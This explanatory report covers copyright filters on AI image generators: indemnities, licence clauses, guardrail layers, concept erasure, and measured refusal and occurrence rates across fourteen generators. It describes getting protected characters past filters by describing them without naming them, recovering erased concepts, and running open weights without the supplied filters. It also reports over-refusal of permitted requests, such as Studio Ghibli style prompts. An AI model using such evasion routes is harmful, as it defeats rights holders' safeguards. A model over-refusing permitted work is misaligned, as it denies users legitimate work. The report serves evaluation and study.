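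Customers who use finished Microsoft products, such as its Copilot assistants, can't change the safeguards and don't have to meet these conditions. But when Microsoft first announced its promise for Copilot, it required customers to use the built-in filters and not to attempt to generate infringing material. Directions on Microsoft (2023) quotes a critic named Cherry, who warned that these terms could be a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft, since people often don't know whether they have a right to use something. The objection is fair for customers who misjudge fair use, but weaker for those who deliberately ask for Batman.

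The promise also excludes some things that filters may block. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* gives the example of a customer who generates a logo that happens to resemble an existing trademark, which the commitment would not cover. A filter may block logos as well as characters, so the customer accepts refusals over trademarks without getting protection against trademark claims.

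Google and Adobe made similar promises to business customers in 2023. Google excluded customers who intentionally tried to infringe, and it expected customers to use tools such as source citations to help them use the output responsibly. Adobe offered its indemnity to large customers for pictures from Firefly, its image generator, and said in its marketing that it could offer this because the training data was licensed.

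An indemnity makes it expensive to switch off a required safeguard, because the customer loses the cover. Suppose an advertising agency has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a copyright claim that would cost it $225,000 in damages and legal fees. Cover for that claim is worth $225 a year on average. If the safeguard costs the agency more than that in lost work, it would do better on average to give up both. But a small agency might not survive a $225,000 bill, so it will probably keep the safeguard and put up with the refusals.

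### Copyright-risk scores

Customers who must test for copied material may want someone else to do it. Cheng (2026), in *Can a Copyright Risk Detector for AI-Created Media Protect Artists and Studios?*, reports on CopySight, a startup whose tool is meant to show studios and artists whether media they made with AI violates copyright. No program can settle that legal question alone, so such a tool can at most measure resemblance to protected works and estimate the risk from that.

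The sellers of such scores earn more when their customers worry more about lawsuits. They also have a reason to set the threshold for a warning low. A studio will blame the seller if it is sued over a picture the tool passed, but if it discards a lawful picture, it will probably never find out that the warning was wrong. A buyer should therefore ask how often the tool flags lawful pictures as well as how many infringing ones it catches. An independent tester would be a better source for both figures than the seller.

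### Adobe Firefly and licensed training data

A developer can also reduce the need for a filter through its choice of training data. Adobe trained Firefly on licensed and public-domain material, according to gen-ai.news' *Disney bets on Adobe's Firefly to create brand-safe AI models* (2026). If the data contain few pictures of Darth Vader, the model is less likely to learn to link his name, or words such as "black helmet", to his features. It then draws him less often and less accurately, so a filter has fewer pictures to stop. The method is imperfect. Alkhatib and colleagues found that a model trained only on openly licensed images still drew SpongeBob.

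On 9 November 2026, Adobe (2026) announced a multi-year alliance with Disney that uses training data in the opposite way. Adobe's Firefly Foundry service customises private models with Disney's characters, settings and visual styles so that the models draw them reliably. Disney's theme park designers already use one to turn rough sketches into finished concept art, and the first film projects will cover post-production and visual effects.

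Disney owns Buzz Lightyear, so the private model its designers use needs no filter for Disney's own characters. The remaining copyright risk is that the model draws another company's character, which should be less likely because it was built on licensed data. Adobe markets the results as "commercially safe", but that is not a measured failure rate.

Disney reportedly refused to let OpenAI train on its characters, but it lets Adobe train on them for models that Disney's own teams use. Brand safety is also much easier to enforce inside a company, where designers who misuse a character answer to a manager. Lionsgate, the studio behind the *John Wick* films, has a similar arrangement. *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts* (Chitwood, 2026) reports that the studio is investing in the AI company Runway and will make short films from its own franchises. Neither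 arrangement gives fans permission to generate the characters.

### Filter clauses in open-weight licences

A developer that releases a model's weights can still attach conditions to the download. The *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* from Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the FLUX image models, requires users either to run content filters against "unlawful or infringing content" or to review each picture for such content before showing or sharing it.

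The second option doesn't require any refusals. A hobbyist who generates images of Batman and never shares them has nothing to review under this clause, although a separate clause forbids uses that infringe other people's rights. The licence doesn't specify how well a filter must work.

Black Forest Labs supplies filters that users can run on both prompts and finished pictures. The filters check for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content and for intellectual property infringement, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the description published with one of its models. The company may also contact known users at random to verify that they have filters or a review process.

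Unlike Microsoft's indemnity, which protects users, this one protects Black Forest Labs. Users must cover the company's losses from claims over the pictures they generate, including claims that arise because they failed to install a required filter. The indemnity is valuable when the user is a large company, but worth very little when the user is a teenager with a gaming computer who probably couldn't pay.

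Businesses that pay to run the models on their own computers have similar duties. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026), revised in August, also allow the company to require reasonable filters that it provides or endorses. Customers must also report data such as the number of pictures they generate. The company can supervise these customers much more easily than anonymous hobbyists because it has their names and collects their fees.

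For everyone else, the clause is difficult to enforce. The filters are separate programs, so a user can run the model without them. The software company Unsloth has also republished the FLUX.2 weights so people can download them without using the original access page. The licence still applies to those copies, but Black Forest Labs may not know who has them.

The company took stronger measures against sexual abuse imagery. It removed known abuse images from the training data and trained the model further to resist producing sexual images of children or non-consensual intimate imagery. Before release, outside testers tried about 2,800 prompts on the new model and on rival open models. The company describes no comparable training against famous characters. Removing the supplied filters therefore removes the main technical barrier to generating Batman but leaves some protection against abuse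 imagery in the weights.

The filter clause could help Black Forest Labs against a claim of contributory infringement, as evidence that it didn't intend its users to infringe. The random checks could hurt it in a vicarious liability claim, because a plaintiff might cite them as proof that the company can supervise its users. But the right to ask whether somebody has installed a filter is much weaker than Midjourney's ability to inspect every prompt and picture.

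## How a copyright filter works, from prompt to finished image

Suppose a parent making a birthday invitation uploads a photo of their son to an image generator and types "my son as a video game plumber, jumping over a green pipe". The prompt doesn't name a character, but the picture may well show the boy as Mario. The request can pass through up to six guardrails: a list of blocked names, a language model that checks the prompt, a prompt rewriter, a check of the uploaded photo, steering while the picture forms, and a check of the finished picture.

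Developers publish little about their copyright filters. The most detailed public accounts are the system cards OpenAI releases with its models, which mainly describe safety restrictions. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) is unusual because it also covers copyright, trademarks and artists' styles.

### Blocked names

The simplest filter compares the prompt with a list of names. If it finds a match, the system refuses the request or sends it for a closer check. OpenAI kept such lists for DALL·E 3 in several categories, including living artists. The comparison takes very little computation, and staff can add a name as soon as a studio complains.

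The birthday request passes because it contains no character's name. A list of blocked names can also stop innocent prompts. The 50 characters that He and colleagues tested include Link, Woody, Thor and Olaf. A filter that blocks those words wherever they appear would refuse prompts for a chain link, a woody hillside, the Norse god Thor or a Norwegian king named Olaf.

### The language-model check

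A language model can check the whole prompt against the developer's written policy and allow or refuse it. It can connect "video game", "plumber" and "green pipe" with Mario, and distinguish Thor the god from Thor the Marvel character if the prompt gives enough context. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card, from April 2026, describes screening requests at this stage with trained classifiers, which are programs that sort them into fixed categories. By September, a language model did this job, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*.

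The main drawback is over-refusal, which can rise sharply for a small gain in blocking. For the image generator it added to GPT-4o in March 2025, OpenAI (2025) compared two set-ups on thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to defeat the safeguards. One set-up blocked prompts and finished pictures, and the other also let the chat model refuse requests. The chat model's refusals cut the rate of unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the rate at which permitted requests were refused from 5.9% to 14.4%. The test covered OpenAI's content policies in general, and testers write more borderline prompts than ordinary users do, so error rates for copyright in ordinary use may differ.

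Language models can also apply a rule inconsistently. In 2025 OpenAI blocked the names of individual artists but allowed the styles of studios. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT still sometimes refused requests for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, citing copyright.

A cheaper way to judge meaning is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or picture, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

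cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* and *b* are lists of numbers, the embeddings of the prompt and of a character's name. The program computes *a* · *b* by multiplying each number in *a* by the number in the same position in *b* and adding the products. ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and ‖*b*‖ is the same for *b*. The formula gives 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The filter flags the prompt if this value reaches a chosen threshold.

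Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the prompt is (3, 4) and "Mario" is (4, 3), then *a* · *b* is 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A threshold of 0.9 would flag the prompt. Lowering the threshold catches more descriptions of Mario but also flags more requests for ordinary plumbers.

He et al. provide some evidence on how well similarity predicts whether an image will show a character. They generated 100 descriptions of each of 50 characters and ranked them by how similar their embeddings were to that of the character's name. The top-ranked descriptions produced 24 of the characters, and the bottom-ranked ones produced 16. Similarity is therefore only a weak predictor, at least when comparing descriptions of the same character.

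### Rewriting the prompt

A system can change a request instead of refusing it. When a user typed a prompt for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 wrote a longer version for the image generator. The added detail improved the pictures, but GPT-4 also removed the names of public figures and described branded objects generically. In one of OpenAI's examples, "Lebron James as a jockey" became "a professional basketball player as a jockey".

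OpenAI also instructed the rewriter to replace the name of any creative professional or studio with a description of the style, according to a rule reproduced in The Decoder's *Nach diesen Regeln generiert OpenAIs DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT eure KI-Bilder*. Another version of the rule, in The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, applied to artists who had lived in the last 100 years and allowed references to older ones. Both versions go further than copyright law, which protects an artist's pictures but not the style itself.

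A rewritten prompt can fail by describing the character too closely. When He and colleagues simulated DALL·E 3's rewriter, it removed the name "Mario" but kept words that lead a model to him, describing a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Failed rewrites contained an average of 0.67 of the five words that appeared most often beside a character's name in image captions, compared with 0.39 for successful ones.

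Rewriting can also add things the user didn't request. OpenAI had instructed the rewriter to describe people more diversely, and it rewrote a prompt about tiny potato kings to include a Filipino man and a young white woman among the potato citizens. That instruction was unrelated to copyright, but a rewriter that removes Mario can spoil a harmless picture in the same way.

The user gets a picture and no error message, so a test that counts refusals will miss this guardrail. Business customers who used DALL·E 3 through Microsoft could see the change, because Microsoft returned the revised prompt with the picture, but they could not turn the rewriting off. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the default rewriting steered prompts away from studio characters, public figures, and sexual or violent content, so the same step served both copyright and safety.

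### The uploaded photo

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) lists image inputs among the new generator's advances over DALL·E 3. A generator that accepts images has to check them as well as the text. OpenAI now runs a second model, which it calls a safety reasoning model, on the uploaded picture and the prompt together. Checking them together matters because the parent's photo and the word "plumber" are each harmless alone.

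A developer can detect copies of known files with hash matching, which compares a compact fingerprint of the uploaded file with the fingerprints of those known files. This can identify a still from a studio's film, even with small changes, but not a new photo of a Mario toy. Detecting Mario in that photo requires a model that recognises the character, and such a model may also flag a photo of a boy wearing a Mickey Mouse T-shirt.

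False alarms also become more likely as a request includes more images. Seedance 2.5 allows up to 30 images per request. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, and its mistakes are independent, a request with 30 harmless images has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Steering the picture as it forms

A developer can influence each step of a diffusion model's noise removal with a negative prompt, a text that lists what the picture should not contain. It works through classifier-free guidance, the standard method for making a diffusion model follow a prompt closely:

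*ε* = *ε*(*z*, *N*) + *w* × [*ε*(*z*, *P*) − *ε*(*z*, *N*)]

*z* is the unfinished picture, *P* is the user's prompt and *N* is the negative prompt. The model estimates the noise in *z* as *ε*(*z*, *P*) when given *P* and as *ε*(*z*, *N*) when given *N*. The program subtracts noise according to the combined estimate *ε*. The guidance scale *w* sets the strength of the effect.

The part in square brackets is the difference between what the user wants and what the developer wants to avoid. When *w* is above 1, the program exaggerates that difference. Suppose the model estimates 0.3 for one point in the picture with "video game plumber" and 0.2 with "Mario". With *w* at 7.5, a common setting, the combined estimate is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1, or 0.95. This moves the picture towards whatever distinguishes a video game plumber from Mario. In ordinary use *N* is empty, and the formula strengthens the effect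 of the prompt.

The developer must already know which character to avoid, so this guardrail depends on an earlier check. It can also remove too much. If the boy in the photo is wearing his own red cap, a negative prompt that includes "red hat" can remove the cap.

OpenAI used a different kind of steering in DALL·E 3 against unintended sexual content. When the output classifier flagged a picture, the system submitted the prompt again and used the classifier to guide the new picture away from whatever had triggered the flag.

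### What rewriting and negative prompts achieved

Luxi He and colleagues tested both methods in 2024 with two measures. The first counts how many of the 50 characters an AI judge finds in the pictures. A system that returned random noise would get a perfect score on that measure, so the second measures how well each picture matches the request. The researchers chose general traits for each character, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, and another model estimated the probability that the picture showed those traits.

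On the open model Playground v2.5, prompts with the characters' names produced about 30 of the 50 characters. Rewriting the prompts reduced this to 14, and using only negative prompts, with the name and ten associated keywords, reduced it to 21. Both together reduced it to about 4. Average fidelity was 0.75 without any guardrail and 0.81 with both, so users would still have got the general type of character they asked for, such as a cartoon mouse. The combination was weaker on a video model, where 11 of 28 characters still appeared.

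If the two methods had worked independently on Playground, about ten characters would have remained instead of four. The combination probably did better because a negative prompt of "Mario" conflicts with a prompt that contains "Mario", and rewriting the prompt removes the conflict. But the test assumed the system had already identified the right character for the negative prompt. The AI judge also makes mistakes, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact counts.

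*Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (Sarna, Li and von Gablenz, 2025), by researchers at the reinsurer Munich Re, used the same 50 characters in December 2025 but had people judge the pictures. It also tested adding one of two texts to the prompt. The "chain-of-thought" text lists steps, ending with a check that the picture is legally distinct from the original. The "task instruction" text asks for inventive shapes, different colours and fantastical clothing.

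The table gives the occurrence rate, the share of prompts that produced a recognisable character. The last column adds whichever of the two texts worked better.

| Model | Name in prompt | Rewriting | Negative prompt | Both | Both, plus added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 68% | 12% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78% | 38% | 16% | 10% | 2% |
| PixArt | 66% | 32% | 44% | 10% | 4% |

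The added texts had little effect on the newer models without the other methods. With the name still in the prompt, Stable Diffusion 3 was at 80% with the chain-of-thought text and 72% with the task instruction. The texts worked much better on Stable Diffusion 2, at 38% and 6%. But Sarna and colleagues had tested several drafts of the task instruction on that model and chosen the wording based on the results, so the 6% probably overstates how well the method works.

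"Chain of thought" is also a misleading term here, because it refers to a language model writing out steps and building on them. These image models only convert the whole text into numbers at the start, so they cannot follow an instruction to consider the finished picture. The task instruction usually worked better, probably because it names visible changes, such as different clothing.

Each of the 50 characters counts for 2%, so the differences in the last column are tiny. Some of the success also came from negative prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 that produced only an empty background, which doesn't infringe copyright but is useless for an invitation.

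### Checking the finished picture

An output classifier scores the finished picture, and the system withholds the picture if the score passes a threshold. This is the only one of the six checks that can catch Mario no matter how he got into the picture. The DALL·E 3 card describes in detail an output classifier for sexual content. An existing network called CLIP converts the picture into an embedding, and a small second model turns the embedding into a score. A copyright filter could use the same design with a second model trained on characters, or it could use cosine similarity to compare the picture's embedding with the embeddings of known characters.

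Copyright filters have difficulty detecting small details, such as a small Mickey Mouse on a T-shirt in a crowd. OpenAI had the same difficulty when filtering unacceptable pictures. Its first classifier caught one of 64 test pictures, many of which had only a small offensive area. The company then cleaned its training labels and made new training examples by pasting parts of sexual images into harmless pictures. It also had the classifier examine three sections of each picture instead of just the centre. The final version caught 50.

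Even a fairly accurate classifier can be wrong most of the times it blocks something. On one of OpenAI's test sets, a late version of its classifier caught 88.1% of sexual images and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the others. Suppose a character filter has the same error rates, and 100 of 10,000 pictures contain a protected character. It correctly blocks 88 pictures and wrongly blocks about 1,030, so 92% of the blocked pictures are harmless. That percentage should be lower in practice, because a test set probably contains a larger share of difficult pictures than ordinary traffic does. Still, developers have to worry more about false alarms when protected characters are rarer.

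DALL·E 3's system card describes output classifiers for sexual content and public figures, but not for copyrighted characters. For these characters, OpenAI says it transforms and refuses prompts, and admits that it cannot anticipate every case. That fits He and colleagues' finding that DALL·E 3 blocked prompts that named Mario but drew him from a description.

OpenAI's test of prompts for public figures shows that later layers stop many requests that ChatGPT lets through. The test used 500 real prompts that were likely to produce an image of a famous person. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image system, including its output classifier, refused another 29.0%. Most of the remaining prompts produced images without a public figure, and 0.7% of the 500 produced an image of one.

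In ChatGPT Images 2.5, the same safety reasoning model checks both uploads and the finished picture. OpenAI reports results for sexual content, hate, violence and several other categories, but not for copyright. Outsiders therefore have to measure the copyright filters of current products themselves.

### Erasing a concept from the model

People who download a model can run it without a separate filter, so concept erasure changes the model's weights instead. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that needs only the concept's name and no pictures.

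They start with two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and training changes the other. At each training step, the changing copy produces a partly finished picture of the concept, such as a painting in the style of Van Gogh. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in it twice, once with the name as a prompt and once without a prompt. The two estimates give the target:

target = *ε*₀(*x*, *t*) − *η* × [*ε*₀(*x*, *c*, *t*) − *ε*₀(*x*, *t*)]

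*x* is the partly finished picture, *t* the step in the noise-removal process and *c* the concept to erase. *ε*₀(*x*, *c*, *t*) is the frozen copy's noise estimate with the concept as a prompt, and *ε*₀(*x*, *t*) is its estimate without one. *η* sets the strength of the erasure. The training program adjusts the changing copy to minimize the squared difference between its estimate for the prompt *c* and the target.

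If the frozen copy estimates 0.2 without a prompt and 0.3 with "Van Gogh", the name adds 0.1. With *η* at 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.1. After 1,000 such updates, the name pushes the picture away from Van Gogh's style about as much as it used to push towards it. A negative prompt uses similar arithmetic, but here the effect is stored in the model's weights.

The method divides each picture's probability by a second probability, the chance that somebody would label the picture with the concept, raised to the power *η*. For example, two pictures might start out equally likely, but there is a 90% chance that somebody would label the first a Van Gogh and a 1% chance for the second. When *η* is 1, the second picture becomes 90 times as likely as the first.

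What the training removes depends on which weights it changes. The cross-attention weights connect the prompt to the picture, so changing only those erases an artist's style when the prompt names the artist and mostly leaves other styles alone. Changing the other weights removes a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend this for nudity. When used to erase Van Gogh's style, this approach also damaged the styles of other painters.

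The researchers tested the first approach on one comics series and four living or recent artists, including Kelly McKernan, who sued Stability AI in 2023. Participants saw five real works by an artist and rated how similar a sixth image was to those works. They rated images from the model with the artist's style erased as less similar than images made with two other methods, one of which used the artist's name as a negative prompt.

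*All but One* (2023) found that the method tended to replace the erased concept with something unrelated and to disturb concepts it should have left alone. Later methods aim for smaller changes. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) changes only early weights in the text encoder, the component that converts the prompt into numbers. According to *ACE* (2025), a method called MACE can erase 100 concepts from one model, but the studios suing Midjourney own far more than 100 characters.

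*ACE* cites work in which specially constructed prompts often brought back erased concepts, which contradicts Gandikota and colleagues' claim that users could not circumvent erasure even with access to the weights. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) points out that researchers have paid little attention to whether a concept stays erased when somebody trains the model further. People routinely do this with downloaded models for unrelated purposes, so a developer can't assume that an erased character will stay erased in every copy.

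Newer kinds of generators need different versions of the method. *Obliviate* (2026) applies erasure to autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. One of its test concepts is the Coca-Cola logo, which is mainly a trademark issue. Stronger erasure generally worked better but reduced the quality of other pictures, severely so on one of the three models.

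### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the missing artists

A model can also get worse at a style even if nobody filtered that style out. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, and users soon complained that it was bad at nudes, celebrities and the styles of named artists. Many concluded that the company had removed artists' work because of copyright.

Stability filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, with limited success. On 4,703 test prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 pictures with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Stability said it had not filtered out artists, but it had replaced OpenAI's CLIP, the text encoder used in earlier versions, with an open alternative trained on different data. The new encoder had evidently learned weaker links between artists' names and their styles, so a name in the prompt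 had less effect even if the artist's pictures were still in the training data.

Stability had changed the encoder and the data at the same time, and filtering the data and retraining took 150,000 hours on graphics processors. Almost nobody could afford to repeat the training with one change at a time, so users could not separate the effects of the two changes. The results from Munich Re also count against a copyright explanation. Stable Diffusion 2 drew 68% of famous characters when prompted with their names, and a company worried enough about copyright to remove obscure illustrators is unlikely to have left in characters like Mickey Mouse.

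### Near access-freeness

None of these methods comes with a guarantee. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, tried to provide one by comparing a model with a "safe" model that never had access to the copyrighted work. In the strictest version of their definition, a model is *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt *x*, every picture *y* and every copyrighted work *C*:

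log₂ [*p*(*y*|*x*) / *s*(*y*|*x*)] ≤ *k*

*p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model returns *y* when it receives *x*, and *s*(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for a model trained without *C*. The limit *k* is in bits, and each additional bit allows the ratio to double. If *V* is the set of all pictures substantially similar to *C*, it follows that:

*p*(*V*|*x*) ≤ 2ᵏ × *s*(*V*|*x*)

If *k* is 10, the real model can be at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to produce something similar to *C*. If the safe model would do this by accident once in a billion pictures, the real model would do it at most about once in a million. But if the safe model would do it once in a hundred pictures, the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't rule anything out.

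To build such a model, a developer can split the training data into two halves, so that each copyrighted work is in only one of them, and train a model on each half. For each possible picture, the developer takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose each model has memorised a different picture, which it produces half the time, and otherwise draws from the same range of harmless pictures. Each memorised picture has a probability of 50% in one model and zero in the other, so the combined model never produces it. Scaling doubles the probability of everything else, which gives a *k* of 1.

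This works for a single photograph but not for Mario. Both halves of the data contain pictures of him, so both models can draw him and the lower probability is still high. Leaving him out of one half would mean finding every poster, toy and fan drawing. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann similarly object in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) that a developer would have to remove all duplicates of a work and all similar works. He et al. say explicitly that the approach will not work for characters.

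The bound also differs from the legal test, which requires a copyright owner to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. The law allows independent creation, and Vyas and colleagues hoped to establish something close to it by showing that the picture resembles what a model without access to the work would have made. But a developer that trained on the work did have access. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Vyas and colleagues left open whether courts would accept their approach.

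The bound also limits only a probability, whereas a court judges a particular picture. If that probability is one in a million, a service that makes 100 million pictures could still produce about 100 infringing ones, and the copyright owner needs only one to sue. The bound also leaves out much of what the law considers. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023), Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that such measures are too strict in some cases, because they restrict lawful uses such as fair use, and too lenient when many works in the training data contain the same protected expression.

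*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still reproduce its training data word for word. The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so small amounts of information from many answers can add up to a complete work. Cohen proposes to protect users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never trained on it or anything derived from it. The parent with the birthday invitation is roughly such a user. But the method Cohen proves sufficient also requires that each work's protected expression appear only once in the training data, and no large collection of web images meets that condition for Mario.

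## How often protected characters are refused, and what is refused by mistake

Developers rarely publish failure rates for their copyright filters, so outsiders have to estimate them by sending prompts and counting the results. The most detailed count comes from Hoag and colleagues, who work for Sony and tested fourteen image generators in March 2026. Their figures measure how much gets past the filters, but not how many harmless requests are refused, because every prompt described something protected. There is much less evidence on those mistaken refusals.

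### Two rates for fourteen generators

The researchers had a language model, Llama 3.1, list famous and less famous subjects in five categories: celebrities, superheroes and villains, other comic and cartoon characters, video game characters, and commercial logos. The 201 subjects include Mickey Mouse, Taylor Swift and the carmaker Tata Motors. Each subject has nine prompts, for a total of 1,809. Three prompts name the subject, and two of those add a description of up to 60 words. The other six describe the subject without naming it, in about 30 words, about 60 words or a list of up to 50 keywords.

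A prompt can end in a refusal, in a picture with nothing recognisable in it, or in a picture that a detector recognises as showing a protected character, a celebrity or a logo. The study uses two rates:

refusal rate = refused prompts ÷ all prompts

occurrence rate = prompts that produce something recognisable ÷ all prompts

A generator can lower its occurrence rate by refusing more prompts, because refused prompts still count in the total. The last column of the table removes this effect by dividing the occurrence rate by the share of prompts that the generator did not refuse.

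| Generator | Refusal rate | Occurrence rate | Recognisable, among prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 17% | 34% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37% | 14% | 22% |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31% | 19% | 28% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 40% | 48% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 11% | 18% | 20% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 45% | 51% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 6% | 44% | 47% |
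| Imagen 4 (Google) | 5% | 49% | 52% |
| Three Stability AI services | 1% | 38–42% | 38–42% |
| FLUX.1-dev (open) | 0% | 34% | 34% |
| PixArt-Sigma (open) | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open) | 0% | 44% | 44% |

Hoag and colleagues ran the three open models on their own computers without a separate filter, so nothing could refuse a prompt. Generators from the same company had fairly similar refusal rates, and the researchers suggest that these generators share guardrails or follow one company policy.

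Titan refused half of all prompts, but about a third of the prompts it accepted still produced something recognisable. The share was the same for FLUX.1-dev, which refused nothing. This is partly because Titan hardly ever refused logos, so they made up a large part of the prompts it accepted. DALL·E 3 refused far fewer prompts than Titan and had almost the same occurrence rate, probably because it rewrites prompts, which isn't counted as refusal.

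### With and without the name

Titan, Nova Canvas and Gen-4 Image each refused about 80% of the prompts that gave a name. Logos make up 19% of the benchmark, and all three accepted nearly all the logo prompts, so they must have refused almost every named character and celebrity. Adding a long description to the prompt didn't get the name past their filters, although the same method had worked against Stable Diffusion's safety filter in 2022.

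The same three generators differ sharply when the prompt leaves out the name. The study's appendix tables imply that Titan refused 42% of the 60-word descriptions, Nova Canvas 18% and Gen-4 Image 7%. Gen-4 Image therefore seems to rely mainly on names. Titan probably also checks what the prompt means or what the finished picture shows.

Titan's additional refusals may have achieved little. It still produced something recognisable for about 16% of the 60-word descriptions, compared with about 11% for Nova Canvas, which refused less than half as often. Either Titan is better at drawing characters, or many of the prompts it refused would have produced nothing recognisable. The study can't determine which, because nobody outside Amazon can see what the refused prompts would have produced.

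Across all fourteen generators, about half of the prompts that named a character produced a recognisable result, compared with 27–28% of those that only described one. The generators refused 7–8% of prompts without a name, and the overall average implies that they refused roughly 20% of prompts with one.

### Superheroes, logos and celebrities

The next table gives the averages for the 60-word descriptions.

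| Category | Refusal rate | Occurrence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 15% | 48% |
| Other comic and cartoon characters | 9% | 27% |
| Video game characters | 8% | 28% |
| Celebrities | 6% | 8% |
| Logos | 2% | 31% |

Generators refused superheroes and villains most often, and for Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 this was the only category with a refusal rate above 5%. Many of the best-known superheroes belong to Marvel or DC, whose owners, Disney and Warner Bros., are suing Midjourney. Disney also sent Google a warning letter three months before the test. Legal pressure could explain the pattern, but superheroes also wear unusually distinctive costumes, so a filter that treated all characters alike would probably still catch them most often. The study has no results for the same Google models from before the letter, which would help separate the two explanations.

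Legal risk does not explain the results on logos well. Trademark owners can still rely on the Supreme Court's 1982 rule, yet Titan, Nova Canvas and Gen-4 Image refused only 1–2% of logo prompts, compared with roughly 30–70% in the other categories. Developers may have received fewer complaints from brand owners than from film studios. They may also have decided that customers need to make street scenes with shop signs, which is usually lawful. DALL·E 3 is an exception: it refused 24% of logo prompts, its highest rate for any category. It refused only 6% of the 60-word logo descriptions, so it was probably reacting mainly to brand names.

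Celebrities rarely appeared, even though most generators seldom refused to draw them, partly because the descriptions were vague. Daniel Craig's included short dark hair, piercing blue eyes and a strong jawline, which would fit thousands of men. Hoag and colleagues suggest that developers may also have removed celebrities from the training data or altered the faces in finished pictures.

Nano Banana refused 39% of the 30-word descriptions of celebrities and 34% of the 60-word ones, but only 4% of the keyword lists. None of the fourteen generators produced a recognisable celebrity for more than 20% of any type of description, so many of Nano Banana's refusals probably blocked images that would not have shown a recognisable celebrity. Nano Banana's refusal rates are less certain than those of the other generators because it had no error code for content moderation, so the researchers counted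 its "unknown" errors as refusals.

Fame made surprisingly little difference to refusals, given that the owners of famous characters are the most likely to sue. Generators refused more famous subjects only 1.2 times as often as less famous ones, although they drew them 1.7 times as often. Results for Western and East Asian subjects were similar. But even the less famous subjects were famous enough for Llama to list, so these results may not hold for characters from an obscure webcomic. The detector is also more likely to miss less famous subjects, which would exaggerate the difference in how often generators drew the two groups.

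### How reliable the figures are

The detector was a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts pictures. It was right on 67.7% of 14,809 labelled images, compared with 54% for answering "no" every time. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 86% of the images that showed the intended subject and almost half of those that didn't.

The detector's error rate must have been much lower on the generators' pictures than on the labelled images. If it had wrongly flagged half of the generators' pictures, every unfiltered model would have scored close to 50% or higher in every category, but FLUX.1-dev scored 4% for celebrities described in 60 words. The labelled images were probably harder to judge because many were failed attempts by Stable Diffusion to draw the subject. Some may also have shown a different protected character, so flagging them would have been correct. Small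 differences between generators still mean little, but detector errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Imagen 4 and Nova Canvas.

The wording of the prompts may have raised the refusal rates. The prompt for Apple describes it as a "commercial logo/trademark", a phrase that few customers would write and that a language model checking prompts would easily notice. Llama wrote the descriptions, and a filter based on a language model may recognise a language model's writing more readily than a person's. Other flaws, such as a description that gave Wonder Woman golden hair instead of black, would have made recognisable pictures less likely.

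Sony owns a film studio and many video game characters, so it benefits from research showing that filters are weak. That is a reason for caution, but other tests have reached the same basic result. In *How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that generators draw protected characters from descriptions alone. That was another Sony study, but it used human judges. A separate team, He and colleagues, found the same. Hoag and colleagues also stress that a recognisable picture doesn't necessarily infringe anyone's rights.

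### VN.ai's report on newer models

In October 2026 the startup VN.ai published its first quarterly report, which covers 15 image and video models. According to Film Pro's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей* (2026), a Russian article based on Deadline's coverage, Midjourney v8.1 reproduced the studios' characters more often than any other model. All 15 models, including Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, drew a protected character at least once when the prompt didn't name it.

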